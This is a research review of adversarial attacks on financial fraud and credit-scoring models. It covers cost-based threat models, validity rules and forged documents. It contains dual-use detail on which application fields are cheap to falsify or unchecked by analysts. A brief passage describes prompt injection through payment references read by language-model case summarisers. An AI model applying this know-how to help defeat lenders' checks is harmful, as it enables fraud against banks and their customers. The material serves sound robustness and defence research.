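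In *FraudBench*, Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) attacked a neural network trained on Lending Club data and counted the changed records that both altered the model's decision and satisfied all the validity rules they had specified. An attack that ignored the rules produced an average of 3.7 such records per run, while one that recalculated the instalment after every step produced 2,071.0. The instalment formula therefore gave the model very little protection, even though it invalidated almost all the output of the attack that ignored it.

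A record can satisfy the formula and still be unrealistic. Lenders often charge higher interest rates on longer loans. If the lender in the example raised the rate from 12% to 15% a year for the longer term, the instalment would be $237.90, not $222.44. An attack that changed the term but kept the old rate would produce a record with correct arithmetic, but for a loan this lender would never have issued. To work out which changes are feasible, a researcher would need the lender's pricing rules as well as the formula.

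Some links between attributes help the attacker, because one false statement can improve two inputs. If an applicant who earns $4,000 a month and pays $1,000 a month on existing debts claims to earn $5,000, their stated income rises and their debt-to-income ratio falls from 25% to 20%. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, let their attacks change both income and this ratio, but they describe no rule that keeps the two consistent. The attacks could therefore lower the ratio further than the claimed income would justify.

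Looser relationships between attributes are harder to turn into rules. He and colleagues point out that a change in income should fit the person's age and education. No formula connects these, and some 23-year-olds do earn €150,000. A lender would look more closely at that combination, so it raises the attacker's risk even though the record is possible.

### How researchers choose the editable features

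There is no standard method for deciding what an attacker can change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a systematic review, found that 14 studies wrote their constraints by hand using domain knowledge. According to the review, incomplete constraints can let invalid records through or restrict the attack too much. Experiments on the same four public datasets differ in which attributes the attacker can change.

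| Dataset | Study | What the attacker may change |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | Kireev and colleagues | Device type, email domain, card type |
| IEEE-CIS, online payments | Zeng and colleagues | Fields the payer controls, but not internal risk features |
| Home Credit, loan applications | Kireev and colleagues | 28 of the 33 features used |
| German Credit, loan applications | Cartella and colleagues | 16 of 20 features |
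| Lending Club, loans | Niewzwaag and colleagues | Income, debt-to-income ratio, revolving balance, share of revolving limit used, purpose, postcode |
| Lending Club, loans | Zeng and colleagues | Self-reported fields such as loan amount, income, purpose and term |

Kireev and colleagues chose three features in the IEEE-CIS data because they could imagine how someone would change them and estimate a price: $0.10 for the device type, $0.20 for the email domain and about $20 for another type of payment card. The dataset has hundreds of other columns, many with undisclosed meanings, so their choice partly reflects what outsiders can understand about the data. They also left out the transaction amount, which a fraudster chooses, because they treat it as the fixed gain from an attack in their main experiments.

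Even the cheapest changes were effective. With a budget of $10, too little to change the card, the attacker could alter only the device type and email domain, at a combined cost of $0.30. Averaged over three models, these two changes reversed the decision on 45% of the payments that the model had classified correctly. A $30 budget, which also allowed a change of card, raised the figure to 57%. These models had no defence against the attack. A real bank might resist it better if it knew how long the customer had used the email address.

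Zeng and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion from the same dataset. When their attack could alter any feature, as long as categories such as card type stayed valid, it produced 93.7 successful and valid changes per run. When it could alter only features a payer could change, this fell to 4.3. They infer that the model relied mainly on inputs the attacker couldn't change.

The low count may also be due to the limit on the size of changes. The model represents a category as a set of numbers, with a 1 for the value that applies and 0 for the rest, and the attack could move each number by at most 0.1. The original card type could fall from 1 to 0.9 while another rose from 0 to 0.1, but the repair step then restored the original because it still had the highest number. As described, the attack could never switch a category, even one on the editable list. The attack by Kireev and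 colleagues only switched categories, so the low count is weak evidence that payers have little influence over such a model.

Kireev and colleagues divided Home Credit's 28 editable features into six cost groups. An applicant could change the weekday of the application for $0.10, a phone-related field for $10 and a field such as car ownership for $100, on the assumption that a friend could hold the car temporarily. Changes that need a forged document or a lasting change in the applicant's life, such as education or family status, cost $1,000. Each extra dollar of income cost $1. An applicant could also pay someone with excellent credit $10,000 to share an account, which closed half the gap between the applicant's external credit score and the maximum of 1, so moving from 0.5 to 0.75 cost as much as moving from 0.75 to 0.875.

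The paper openly bases these prices on hypothetical scenarios and darknet listings. The price of income is the least convincing. A forger has no reason to charge twice as much for a payslip that shows twice the salary, and an applicant whose lender never checks pays nothing. The paper also treats the editable features as independent and describes them as chosen to avoid mutual dependencies, but some are logically linked. Three features record whether the applicant's registered address, current address and workplace are in different regions, with one feature for each pair. If the registered address is in the same region as both the current address and the workplace, the applicant must live and work in the same region. The attack could change each answer separately for $100 and produce an impossible combination.

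The choice of which features to treat as editable also affects how much accuracy a defence appears to lose. Kireev and colleagues tested a model that ignored every editable feature and was therefore immune to their attacks. On the payment data, its accuracy was 68.5%, compared with 75.5% for the ordinary model. On Home Credit, it was 55.6%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model and 50.1% for random guessing. Most of the ordinary loan model's improvement over guessing came from editable features. A lender that reliably verified half of these features could keep that half in its model and lose less accuracy.

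Cartella and colleagues excluded only four German Credit features from manipulation: credit history, age, other debtors or guarantors, and a field that combines sex and marital status. They presented this as an assumption and said other settings were possible. The attacks could still change the number of existing loans at the same bank, which the bank can look up in its own records. All three attack methods succeeded on every application tried with these exclusions. Because so many other features could be changed, this result is weak evidence of how well the attacks would work against a lender that checks its own records.

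In one example, a refused application passed when only the checking-account entry changed, from a balance below 200 Deutschmarks to no account. This lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127, below the cut-off of 0.192. An applicant could make this change by leaving the account off the form, but only if another bank holds it and no bureau or account-data service reveals it. A lender already knows the balance of any account it holds itself.

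The Lending Club studies disagree about whether applicants can change credit bureau data. Zeng and colleagues assume a borrower can't edit bureau records. Niewzwaag and colleagues let the applicant change two figures that lenders normally get from a bureau: the revolving balance (the debt on credit cards and similar accounts) and the share of the credit limit in use. An applicant can lower both by repaying debt, but that costs money and may make the person a better credit risk.

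Niewzwaag and colleagues' attacks also did not account for whether Lending Club had verified a borrower's income, although the data recorded this and the models used it as an input. The attacks could edit the same features for every borrower, so they could raise a verified income as easily as an unverified one. They could move each numerical feature by a tenth of its range. If incomes in the data ran from zero to $250,000, they could add $25,000 without any supporting document.

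Their results nevertheless show that an attack does less damage when it can change only the listed features. The neural network's area under the ROC curve was about 0.90 on unaltered data. The stronger gradient attack reduced it to 0.74 in a preliminary test where every feature could be changed, and to 0.87 at the same attack strength when only the six listed features could be. Removing the two bureau features from the list would probably have reduced the damage further.

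Restricting which features an attack may alter can increase the number of valid attacks. On Lending Club, Zeng and colleagues found that freezing the features a borrower can't change raised the number of valid successful attacks from 2,071.0 to 2,832.3. Only 73% of successes were valid without the restriction, which implies about 2,830 successes in total. The restricted attack therefore succeeded about as often, and all of its successes were valid. A likely reason is that freezing bureau records stops the attack from making them contradict each other, for example by giving someone more open accounts than total accounts.

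*Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* says that it enforces its restrictions "conceptually", through a mathematical step that moves a changed record back into a plausible range. The step is only as realistic as the range its designer chooses. None of these experiments used a lender's records of which statements it checked and how often the checks caught a lie. Berg and colleagues' study of loan officers gives better evidence of which attributes are easier to change, because the officers' behaviour showed that debts were easier to change than income.

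Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the cost of changing each feature, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs should also withstand one who pays more. But if the bound is far too low, useful features look too cheap to fake to be worth using, and the bank may refuse sound borrowers to guard against a forgery that hardly anyone could afford.

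### Forged documents, faces and voices

Generative AI mainly makes it easier to fake inputs that a bank verifies by looking or listening. In November 2024 FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit, warned banks that criminals were using generative AI to alter or create identity documents. Since 2023, it had seen more suspicious activity reports that mentioned deepfakes (generated or altered images, video or audio of a person). Part of that increase may be due to bank staff learning what to look for.

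FATF's *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* says deepfakes, once rare, are increasingly prevalent. It warns that criminals can use them to bypass traditional controls "with alarming ease", including digital identity verification and the checks banks make on new customers. In March 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Law passed this warning on to the dealers it regulates (*FATF Publications*, 2026). The World Economic Forum, which is not a public authority, shares FATF's concern about remote verification, and its *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) calls deepfakes a material threat to digital identity systems.

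These warnings all report that forgery has become easier, but that doesn't establish a measured fall in the cost of getting past a check. That cost also depends on how often forgeries pass. Suppose a forged document costs €200 and one in four passes. Each success then costs €800 on average. If software cuts the price to €5 and the pass rate stays the same, the average falls to €20. If banks respond with better checks and only one in a hundred passes, the average rises to €500. Each failure may also expose the name, device or address that the forger used, a loss not included in the price of the software.

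Generated images and voices save fraudsters the most where they are the only evidence. A lender that accepts a photograph of a payslip has no independent record of the salary, and one that phones an employer may hear a generated voice. A generated face can help a fraud ring open an account remotely in the name of someone who doesn't exist. None of these forgeries changes the tax authority's records, the credit bureau's file or the age of the account. A lender that gets income data directly from the tax authority is therefore less exposed than one that asks for better photographs.

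In 2022, Kireev and colleagues used $1,000 as an example cost for changes that require forged documents or a lasting change in status. A defender who wants a safe lower bound today should probably use a smaller figure wherever the check relies on a document image. That reduction wouldn't apply to a status that the lender confirms in an official register.

### Text fields read by language models

Applicants and payers can also write free text, such as a job title, a payment reference or a letter explaining an unusual deposit. A traditional scoring model leaves out most of this text or reduces it to a category. A language model that summarises cases for an analyst takes the text itself as input. It may treat a plausible but false explanation as true, or follow an instruction hidden in the text as if it came from the bank, a problem known as prompt injection.

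Such text is about as easy to change as an input can be, because its author controls every word. A payment reference even lets the sender put text into somebody else's record. The bank can check the facts in an explanation but not an instruction, because an instruction doesn't state any.

The experiments on editable features tested attacks on models that read tables, so they don't show whether anyone has misled a bank's case reviewer with text. Niewzwaag and colleagues, for example, removed both the job title and the borrower's own title for the loan before training. A documented case would have to include the model's assessment with and without the misleading text. It would also have to include the decision that followed, because an analyst who reads the file may notice what the model missed.

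## How the threat model differs from computer vision

Many of the attacks researchers run on loan and payment data come from software written for images. Cartella and colleagues took three such attacks from a public library and ran them unchanged on the German Credit applications. None got a refused application approved, because the attacks stopped as soon as the risk score fell below 0.5, while the lender in the experiment refused anyone above 0.192. Once the team supplied the correct cut-off, all three attacks succeeded every time, although up to 87% of the values they produced were unrealistic. The cut-off is easy to correct, but it is harder to replace the assumptions image research makes about what attackers want and what limits them.

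### The standard formulation for images

The usual attack on an image classifier solves this problem:

maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, written as a list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered picture. The model f turns x′ into a prediction, and y is the correct label. The loss ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the correct label, and the attacker wants to make it large. The expression ‖x′ − x‖ₚ is the distance between the two pictures, and ε (epsilon) is the largest distance the researcher allows.

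The p in Lp sets how distance is measured. L1 adds up the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest single change. Researchers also use L0, which counts the changed values. If the limit ε is 8 under L∞, each pixel can move by up to 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so a pixel with the value 120 stays between 112 and 128. A person would hardly notice such changes, so the limit roughly guarantees that the picture still looks the same and shows the same thing.

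Most attacks search for x′ with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes which direction of change in each pixel would increase the loss, moves every pixel a small step that way, and pulls back any pixel past the limit. It repeats these steps, often dozens of times.

### Where it fails for financial records

A loan record mixes dollars, years, counts and categories. Without rescaling, a $1 rise in income counts as the same distance as an extra year of account age. Researchers therefore usually divide each number by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies between customers. This makes the numbers comparable, but not equally hard to change. Suppose the standard deviation is $40,000 for income and five years for account age. An ε of 0.1 then allows a change of $4,000 in income or six months in account age. An applicant can overstate their income by $4,000 in seconds on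 a form that nobody checks, but has to wait six months for the account to age.

A single limit, ε, on how far each feature can move suits categories even less well than numbers. In the attack by Zeng and colleagues, a limit of 0.1 prevented records from ever switching category. Switching a record from one phone type to another would require an ε above 0.5, which would also let every number in the record move by half a standard deviation, or $20,000 of income in this example.

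Attacks that ignore validity rules can make a model look more vulnerable than it is. On Sparkov, a set of simulated card payments, one such attack by Zeng and colleagues cut a neural network's PR-AUC from 0.626 to 0.005, but none of the altered records were valid. When the attack repaired the categories after each step, the PR-AUC fell only to 0.440. The treatment of invalid records also affected which model looked safest. On the IEEE-CIS payments, the neural network was the most robust to a black-box attack when invalid records counted, but gradient-boosted trees ranked first when the team discarded them. Neither ranking shows how the models would perform against someone who submits only valid payments.

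The idea of an invisible change also loses its meaning. Kireev and colleagues ask whether anyone would call a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, imperceptible. An analyst can read either value. The analyst also normally sees only the payment the thief submitted, so how much it differs from an earlier version the thief never sent doesn't affect whether it looks suspicious.

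The formulation used for images gives the attacker the same reward for every misclassification, but a thief who gets a $2,000 payment past the bank earns ten times as much as from a $200 payment. The thief can therefore afford to spend more on getting the larger payment through.

Finally, an image attack has to preserve the content of the picture. If someone repaints a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, a model that reads it as a speed limit is correct. Kireev and colleagues drop this requirement and count any feasible change that gets the attacker the desired decision within the budget. That suits payment fraud, because changing the amount of a fraudulent payment doesn't make it legitimate. It suits credit less well, because a borrower who repays a debt to raise their score may actually be a better risk.

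### Cost, gain and utility

The replacement that Kireev and colleagues proposed in 2022 measures changes by what they cost the attacker. The cost of turning record x into x′ is the sum of a price for each changed feature:

c(x, x′) = Σ cᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ)

The price can depend on the direction of the change, so raising a stated income can cost more than lowering it. The gain, g, is what the attacker receives if the altered record gets the desired decision. Utility is the difference:

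u = g(x′) − c(x, x′)

The paper defines two attackers. A cost-bounded attacker has a fixed budget ε, now in dollars, and makes any successful change with c(x, x′) ≤ ε. A utility-bounded attacker makes a successful change only if u is at least τ, the smallest profit the attacker will accept. If the gain doesn't depend on the changes, the utility-bounded attacker in effect has a different budget for each record, equal to g(x) − τ.

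Suppose a thief wants to send $200 from one stolen account and $2,000 from another. The bank will block both payments unless the thief makes a new device look like the customer's own, which we assume costs $300 per account.

| | $200 payment | $2,000 payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of changing the device | $300 | $300 |
| Utility if the payment passes | −$100 | $1,700 |
| Cost-bounded attacker with $250 per record | No attack | No attack |
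| Cost-bounded attacker with $500 per record | Attack | Attack |
| Utility-bounded attacker, τ = $0 | No attack | Attack |
| Utility-bounded attacker, τ = $1,800 | No attack | No attack |

The attacker with a $500 budget loses $100 on the small payment, which a sensible attacker would avoid. A fixed budget is still realistic for someone who has only $250 and can't borrow the rest, however profitable the large payment would be. An L∞ limit can't distinguish the two payments, because the device change has the same length in both.

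The formula leaves out failed attempts. In this framework, the attacker can see the model's score for any record before paying for the changes, but a real thief often has to pay first. If the $300 is spent whether or not the $2,000 payment passes, the thief needs at least a 15% chance of success to break even.

### An experiment with prices

Kireev and colleagues tested these attackers on three datasets: about 600,000 online payments from IEEE-CIS, 300,000 loan applications from Home Credit, and more than 3,400 Twitter accounts run by people or bots. The attacker's gain was the payment amount, the loan amount or the number of followers, respectively. The team attacked logistic regression models, which add up weighted features; gradient-boosted trees; and TabNet, a neural network designed for tables.

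The attack changes one feature at a time. At each step it divides the improvement in the model's score from every possible single change by the price of that change, then makes the change with the highest ratio. Suppose a new device type lowers the fraud score by 0.05 and costs $0.10, while a new card lowers it by 0.40 and costs $20. The device type lowers the score by 0.5 per dollar and the card by only 0.02, so the attack changes the device type first. This greedy search can miss a cheaper combination, but on TabNet its successful attacks cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. Across all models, a few very expensive outliers raised the average excess to 80%, while the median excess was zero. On TabNet the search also succeeded more often, and at lower cost, than a version of PGD that the team adapted to tables.

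| Limit on the attacker | Success on IEEE-CIS | Success on Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget ($10; $1,000 on Twitter) | 45% | 80% |
| Larger budget ($30; $10,000 on Twitter) | 57% | 85% |
| Must at least break even | 56% | 22% |
| No limit | 68% | 87% |

These are averages over the three models. The requirement to break even hardly mattered for payments, because even a new card costs only about $20. But it ruled out most of the attacks on Twitter, where the changes often cost more than the followers were worth. A utility limit therefore matters most when costs and gains are similar.

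The 68% success rate without a budget limit on IEEE-CIS is odd. Changing all three editable features costs $20.30, so a $30 budget already covers every possible change, and removing the limit shouldn't help. When the search kept 10 or 100 candidates at each step instead of one, success without a limit was about 56%. So 57% is probably the better estimate of what this attacker can achieve.

On IEEE-CIS, average utility ranged from roughly $10 to $125 per successful attack, depending on the model. It was highest for TabNet, where nearly every record could be turned into a successful attack. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model was right only 62% of the time even before any attack. On Home Credit, average utility was between $400,000 and $600,000, which counts the whole loan as gain and so assumes the borrower never repays anything.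 The most expensive item on the price list was $10,000. Nearly any attack that works is therefore profitable, and the experiment is of little use for understanding applicants who exaggerate but intend to repay.

### Defences trained on cost or on utility

The team then tried to protect the models with adversarial training, which shows the model altered records with their correct labels. The cost-based version solves

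minimise over θ: the maximum over x′ of ℓ(f_θ(x′), y), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The greedy search needs thousands of predictions per record, which is too slow for training, so the team let categories take fractional values and used PGD. The utility-based version replaces the fixed ε with g(x) − τ, or zero if that is negative. It trains the model to resist expensive changes on large payments and only cheap ones on small payments.

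A useful defence must be more robust than an undefended model and more accurate than the immune model described earlier, which ignores every editable feature. That model lost 7 percentage points of accuracy on IEEE-CIS and about 12 on Home Credit. On Twitter it lost only 0.2 points, so the team left that dataset out of the defence tests. Random guessing scored 0.500 on IEEE-CIS, which suggests the test contained equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. Fraud makes up 3.5% of the original data, so these accuracies don't directly show how many false alarms a bank would get.

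Each defence worked reasonably well against the attacker it was designed for. A cost-bounded attacker profited mainly by spending more than the defender had assumed. On IEEE-CIS, however, training against a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the editable features was the better choice. That budget covers the price of every possible change to those features, so the model can resist the attacks only by learning to ignore the features.

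On Home Credit, training against a cost-bounded attacker gave little protection from a utility-bounded one. When training assumed a $4,000 budget, the utility-bounded attacker's average utility was even higher than against the undefended model. Kireev and colleagues attribute such failures to treating all records equally, but didn't test this explanation. Training plausibly made the model rely less on features that cost under $4,000 to fake and more on expensive ones, such as external credit scores. An applicant seeking a $500,000 loan can easily justify paying $10,000 to improve a credit score.

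The paper averages utility over successful attacks only, which may also contribute. Suppose an undefended model lets through nine attacks worth $100,000 each and one worth $1 million, an average of $190,000. If a defence stops eight of the smaller ones, the average rises to $550,000, but the total falls from $1.9 million to $1.1 million. A higher average therefore doesn't prove that the attacker would earn more overall.

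Utility-based training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and robustness against utility-bounded attackers, and did about as well as cost-based training against cost-bounded ones. The paper recommends it when the defender doesn't know the attacker's objective. The advantage was less clear when the attacker could also change the payment amount. In that case, some models trained against less demanding attacks were more robust than those trained against harder ones. The training method works only for models with gradients, so it can't be applied to the decision trees that banks mostly use.

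### How later research measures effort

The experiment and its prices date from 2022. More researchers have accepted its argument than used its method. In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) agree that attackers are usually rational and care about money, but object that the method requires someone to price each feature of every new dataset. Of the nine earlier attacks on tabular data that they compare, only the one by Kireev and colleagues measured cost in money. Four counted changed features, two used Lp distances, and two weighted each change by the feature's importance.

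*CaFA* measures an attacker's effort by combining the number of changed features with the size of the largest change, scaled to suit each feature. It also searches the data for combinations of values that rarely occur and adjusts each altered record to avoid them. In a phishing example, a web page can't have 100% empty links and 20% external links. None of this needs an expert, so the attack is easy to apply to a new dataset. But the data doesn't show which changes take more effort, so a change in account age counts the same as a change in stated income if the two are equally large after scaling.

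Other recent work stays closer to the image formulation. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) studies models that classify new records by comparing them with labelled examples supplied at the same time. Its attacker knows the model's weights and those examples, and can change inputs only by a limited amount. In its loan example, the attacker may alter any input as long as the result makes sense. For instance, a salary can't be negative. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still used an L∞ limit, which they describe as a first stress test, and left limits based on money and profit to future work.

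### From a list of numbers to a real payment

An altered record is of little use to an attacker if no real payment or application matches it. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a model receives, from the problem space, which contains the real objects behind them. At a bank, those objects are payments, accounts and documents. A function φ converts an object z into its features x, so φ(z) = x.

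With digital images this step hardly matters. An attacker who knows the ideal pixel values can save them as a picture. With payments, or with the Android apps that Pierazzi and colleagues studied, an attacker may know the ideal list of features and still be unable to produce an object that has them. A real change also tends to bring others with it, so the model receives

x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted and η contains the side effects. A thief who sends a small payment to lower a customer's average also raises the number of payments, for example. Side effects can push the score in either direction, and the attacker often can't calculate them beforehand.

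Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the changes. The altered object must still serve the attacker's purpose, so a malicious app has to run and a fraudulent transfer has to reach the thief. The object must also look plausible to a person who inspects it, and it must survive automatic processing, which at a bank might include a rule that rejects inconsistent fields.

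They also prove that a real attack can exist only if an attack exists in the feature space, provided that the permitted changes to the features include everything the attacker could do. A test with an L∞ limit of 0.1 doesn't meet this condition. An attacker can change the device type for ten cents, which moves the record far beyond the limit, so a model can pass the test and still be easy to fool. The model can also fail the test because of records that nobody could produce.

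Attacks can succeed despite the gap between the two spaces. In an experiment on 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues copied pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones and evaded both a leading detector and a version hardened against such attacks. Creating each new app took a few minutes on average. Software is easier to manipulate this way than a bank account, since its author can add harmless code with almost no effort and test the result in private.

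### Whether a changed record has to look normal

He and colleagues disagree with the view that imperceptibility is irrelevant for tables. They argue that people notice changes in a table more easily than in a picture, so an attack should be harder to hide. They propose seven properties of an imperceptible attack, four of which they can calculate:

- Proximity is the Lp distance between the original and altered records.
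- Sparsity is the number of changed features.
- Sensitivity is Σ |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| / σᵢ, where σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature i. It gives more weight to changes in features that vary little between customers.
- Deviation is √((x′ − x) V⁻¹ (x′ − x)ᵀ), where the matrix V records how the features vary together.

Deviation accounts for correlations between features, which L2 distance ignores. Suppose income and requested loan amount have a correlation of 0.8. An applicant who raises both by one standard deviation gets a deviation of 1.05. Raising the loan and lowering the income by one standard deviation each gives 3.16, because large loans seldom go with small incomes. The L2 distance is 1.41 in both cases.

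The other three properties are that certain features stay fixed, values remain possible, and related features remain consistent with each other. He and colleagues checked these by examining individual records.

In tests of five attacks on five datasets, the less noticeable attacks tended to be less effective. Against a neural network on German Credit, the C&W attack succeeded on 62% of the applications with an average L2 distance of 0.44. The DeepFool attack succeeded on 81% with a distance of 1.13, and changed six of the 20 features, compared with about five for C&W. The network's accuracy was 79%, so an attack that reversed every decision, including the wrong ones, would score about 79% on this measure. DeepFool therefore probably reversed nearly all of the network's decisions.

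All four measures compare the altered record with the original, which is a weakness in banking. This is true even of deviation, which the paper presents as a test of whether a record falls outside the normal data. A very unusual application that is changed slightly gets a good score, although it is still very unusual. An analyst would compare it with other customers' applications, or with an earlier one from the same person.

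Cartella and colleagues try to model what an analyst looks at. They weight each change by whether analysts check the field (h is 1 or 0) and by its importance to the model (v, between 0 and 1):

weight = αh + β[(1 − h)(1 − v) + hv]

With α and β both at 0.5, a change to a field of importance 0.8 has a weight of 0.9 if analysts check the field and 0.1 if they don't. This weighting steers the attack toward fields that influence the model but that analysts don't check. It reduced the number of checked fields that one attack changed across 82 risky German Credit applications from 592 to 214. The counts for the other two attacks fell less, from 554 to 465 and from 159 to 133. The team assumed which ten fields analysts would check, and no analyst reviewed the results.

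Researchers used a surrogate model to alter 44 fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to a real production system, which they don't identify. The system gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six automatically. Those six never reached a human reviewer, so it didn't matter whether they would have looked normal to an analyst. It would matter for the transactions that the system still flagged, and in any later audit.

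An attack's cost and how suspicious it looks can be included in the same calculation. Kireev and colleagues suggest reducing the attacker's gain by the expected loss from detection. Suppose a disguise lowers the chance that an analyst stops a $2,000 payment from 40% to 10%. The expected gain rises from $1,200 to $1,800, so the disguise is worth up to $600 to the attacker, or nothing if nobody reviews the payment.

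### How far the contrast holds

The economic view of fraud is partly a return to an older approach. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues analysed spam filtering as a game in which the filter's designer and the spammer each weigh gains against costs. Kireev and colleagues trace cost-based evasion to 2005 work by Lowd and Meek, in which the attacker looks for the lowest-cost change that gets past a classifier. After the discovery of adversarial images in 2013, researchers largely turned to measuring changes by mathematical distance.

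Vision research has also moved beyond tiny changes to pixels. Ben-Tov and colleagues mention stickers that make a model misread traffic signs, and Pierazzi and colleagues discuss printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition. The glasses are visible but have to look ordinary, much as a fraudulent payment does. Some image researchers drop the limit on how much an image can change and accept any picture that people still classify correctly. Mistakes about images can also differ in seriousness, since missing a stop sign is more dangerous than confusing two speed limits. The table compares the default assumptions and lists cases that don't fit them in the last column.

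| | Standard image attack | Attack on a financial record | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the attacker | Lp distance of at most ε | Budget, or a minimum profit | Physical objects such as printed glasses cost money to make |
| Possible changes | Any pixel, independently | Only what the attacker can bring about, with side effects | Stickers change only part of the scene |
| Types of value | Numbers on one scale | Amounts, dates, counts and categories | Some financial datasets contain only numbers |
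| Gain from success | The same for every image | Depends on the payment or loan | Some errors about traffic signs are worse than others |
| Resemblance to the original | Required | Usually irrelevant | A lender may compare a new application with an earlier one |
| Normal appearance | Follows from a small ε | Useful if someone reviews the record | Printed glasses are visible but must look ordinary |
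| True label | Must stay the same | May change | A stolen payment remains fraud whatever its features |

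## Credit applications: false statements and gaming

The best evidence that borrowers falsify applications comes from US mortgages, where researchers can check a statement against a second record or see how the loan turned out. Mark Garmaise (2015), in *Borrower Misreporting and Loan Performance*, found signs of lying without a second record. Significantly more borrowers reported personal assets just above round-number thresholds than just below them, a pattern we wouldn't expect in their real wealth. Suppose 60 borrowers report assets within $5,000 of $100,000, and 40 of them report more than $100,000. An even spread would put 30 on each side, so about ten of the 40 probably had less than $100,000.

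Honest rounding could cause some of this clustering, but it would hardly explain why borrowers who reported assets just above a threshold were almost 25 percentage points more likely to fall behind on payments. The gap exceeded 40 points when nobody had verified the assets. The average delinquency rate in the sample was 20%. The figures don't show who exaggerated, and a broker or loan officer may have entered the number, as at the European bank described earlier.

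In *Who Facilitated Misreporting in Securitized Loans?* (2016), John Griffin and Gonzalo Maturana checked mortgages that banks had packaged into securities against other records, looking for second mortgages missing from the file, buyers who falsely claimed they would live in the property, and inflated valuations. About 48% of the loans had at least one of these problems, and those loans were 51% more likely to become delinquent. The share of applicants who lied could be lower than 48%, since borrowers don't usually write the valuation.

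Buyers lie about living in a property because lenders charge landlords more. In *Owner-Occupancy Fraud and Mortgage Performance*, Elul, Payne and Tilson (2023) matched mortgages with credit bureau data to find borrowers who had claimed to be owner-occupiers but were apparently investors. These borrowers made up a third of all investors and defaulted at a 75% higher rate than declared investors. The practice continued after the 2008 crisis.

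Evidence on income is less direct. *Fraudulent Income Overstatement on Mortgage Applications During the Credit Expansion of 2002 to 2005* (Atif Mian and Amir Sufi, 2017) compares income growth on mortgage applications with income growth in tax records for the same postcode. If applicants' incomes rose by 30% and taxed incomes by 10%, the measured overstatement is 20 percentage points. Measured overstatement was highest in poor areas with low credit scores, which later had high default rates. The gap would also widen if richer people moved into an area, so it can't prove that any particular applicant lied.

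These studies cover approved loans, many of them granted when checks were unusually lax. Their misreporting rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a lender that reads salaries from bank accounts.

### Altered applications that obey the rules

The borrowers in Garmaise's study needed to change only one number, but researchers who test credit models let a program change many at once, which often produces a record that contradicts itself. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2020) found this problem when testing a major bank's real system for overdraft requests in *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*. Standard attacks produced many altered records that fooled the model, but every one broke a rule that the bank's data must follow.

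The team then used a genetic search, which makes many altered copies of an application and scores each one on how many rules it breaks, how the model rates it and how large an overdraft it requests. The search keeps the better copies, combines their values, makes random changes and repeats. This produced thousands of valid applications that fooled the system. The same attack failed after the team retrained the model on these applications, but that doesn't show how the new model would perform against a different attack.

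*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) combines this kind of search with a faster gradient method. It describes the data with four kinds of rule: which fields an attacker can change, each field's range, each field's type, and the relationships between fields. The attack turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. For example, a record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total has a penalty of 2.

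The gradient stage changes the application in the direction that most improves the score after subtracting the penalties. After each step it recalculates any field calculated from other fields, and it halves the step size when progress stalls. Applications that still fail go on to the genetic search. Running the gradient stage first saves time. Against one Lending Club model, the combined attack took 10 seconds, while the genetic search alone took 50.

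The Lending Club test used about 1.2 million loans, of which 20% were unpaid. The attacks altered only unpaid loans that the model had flagged as bad. The table gives the percentage of unpaid loans that five neural networks flagged before and after the combined attack. "Trained" means the network had adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered | Attacked | Trained, unaltered | Trained, attacked |
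|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the five undefended networks missed nearly every altered bad loan, though all five had performed about equally well before the loans were altered. Adversarial training greatly improved two of the five, did little for VIME and ruined the other two. After this training, TabNet no longer flagged any bad loans, even unaltered ones.

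These percentages don't measure how the models treat good borrowers. A model that refused everyone would score 100 in every column, so TabTransformer's rise from 69.5 to 73.9 could mean only that it refused more people. The attack could also change many fields, because the team froze only the 19 under Lending Club's control. That criterion treats credit bureau records as something an applicant could edit.

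When the team left the recalculation of linked fields out of the gradient stage, TabNet still flagged 30.4% of the bad loans, compared with 6.3% when it was included. Such results are sensitive to details. In the 2023 paper, an earlier version of the work, a basic gradient attack cut RLN's figure on Lending Club to 1.9%, but in the 2024 paper an attack with the same name had no effect on it.

### What an applicant would need to know

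*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten levels of attacker knowledge. The best-informed attacker had the model, its training data and the rules linking the fields. The least informed had only similar data from elsewhere to train a surrogate model. On the Lending Club dataset, attacks developed on surrogates fooled the undefended models even when the attacker had none of the original training data, but they failed completely when the attacker didn't know the rules.

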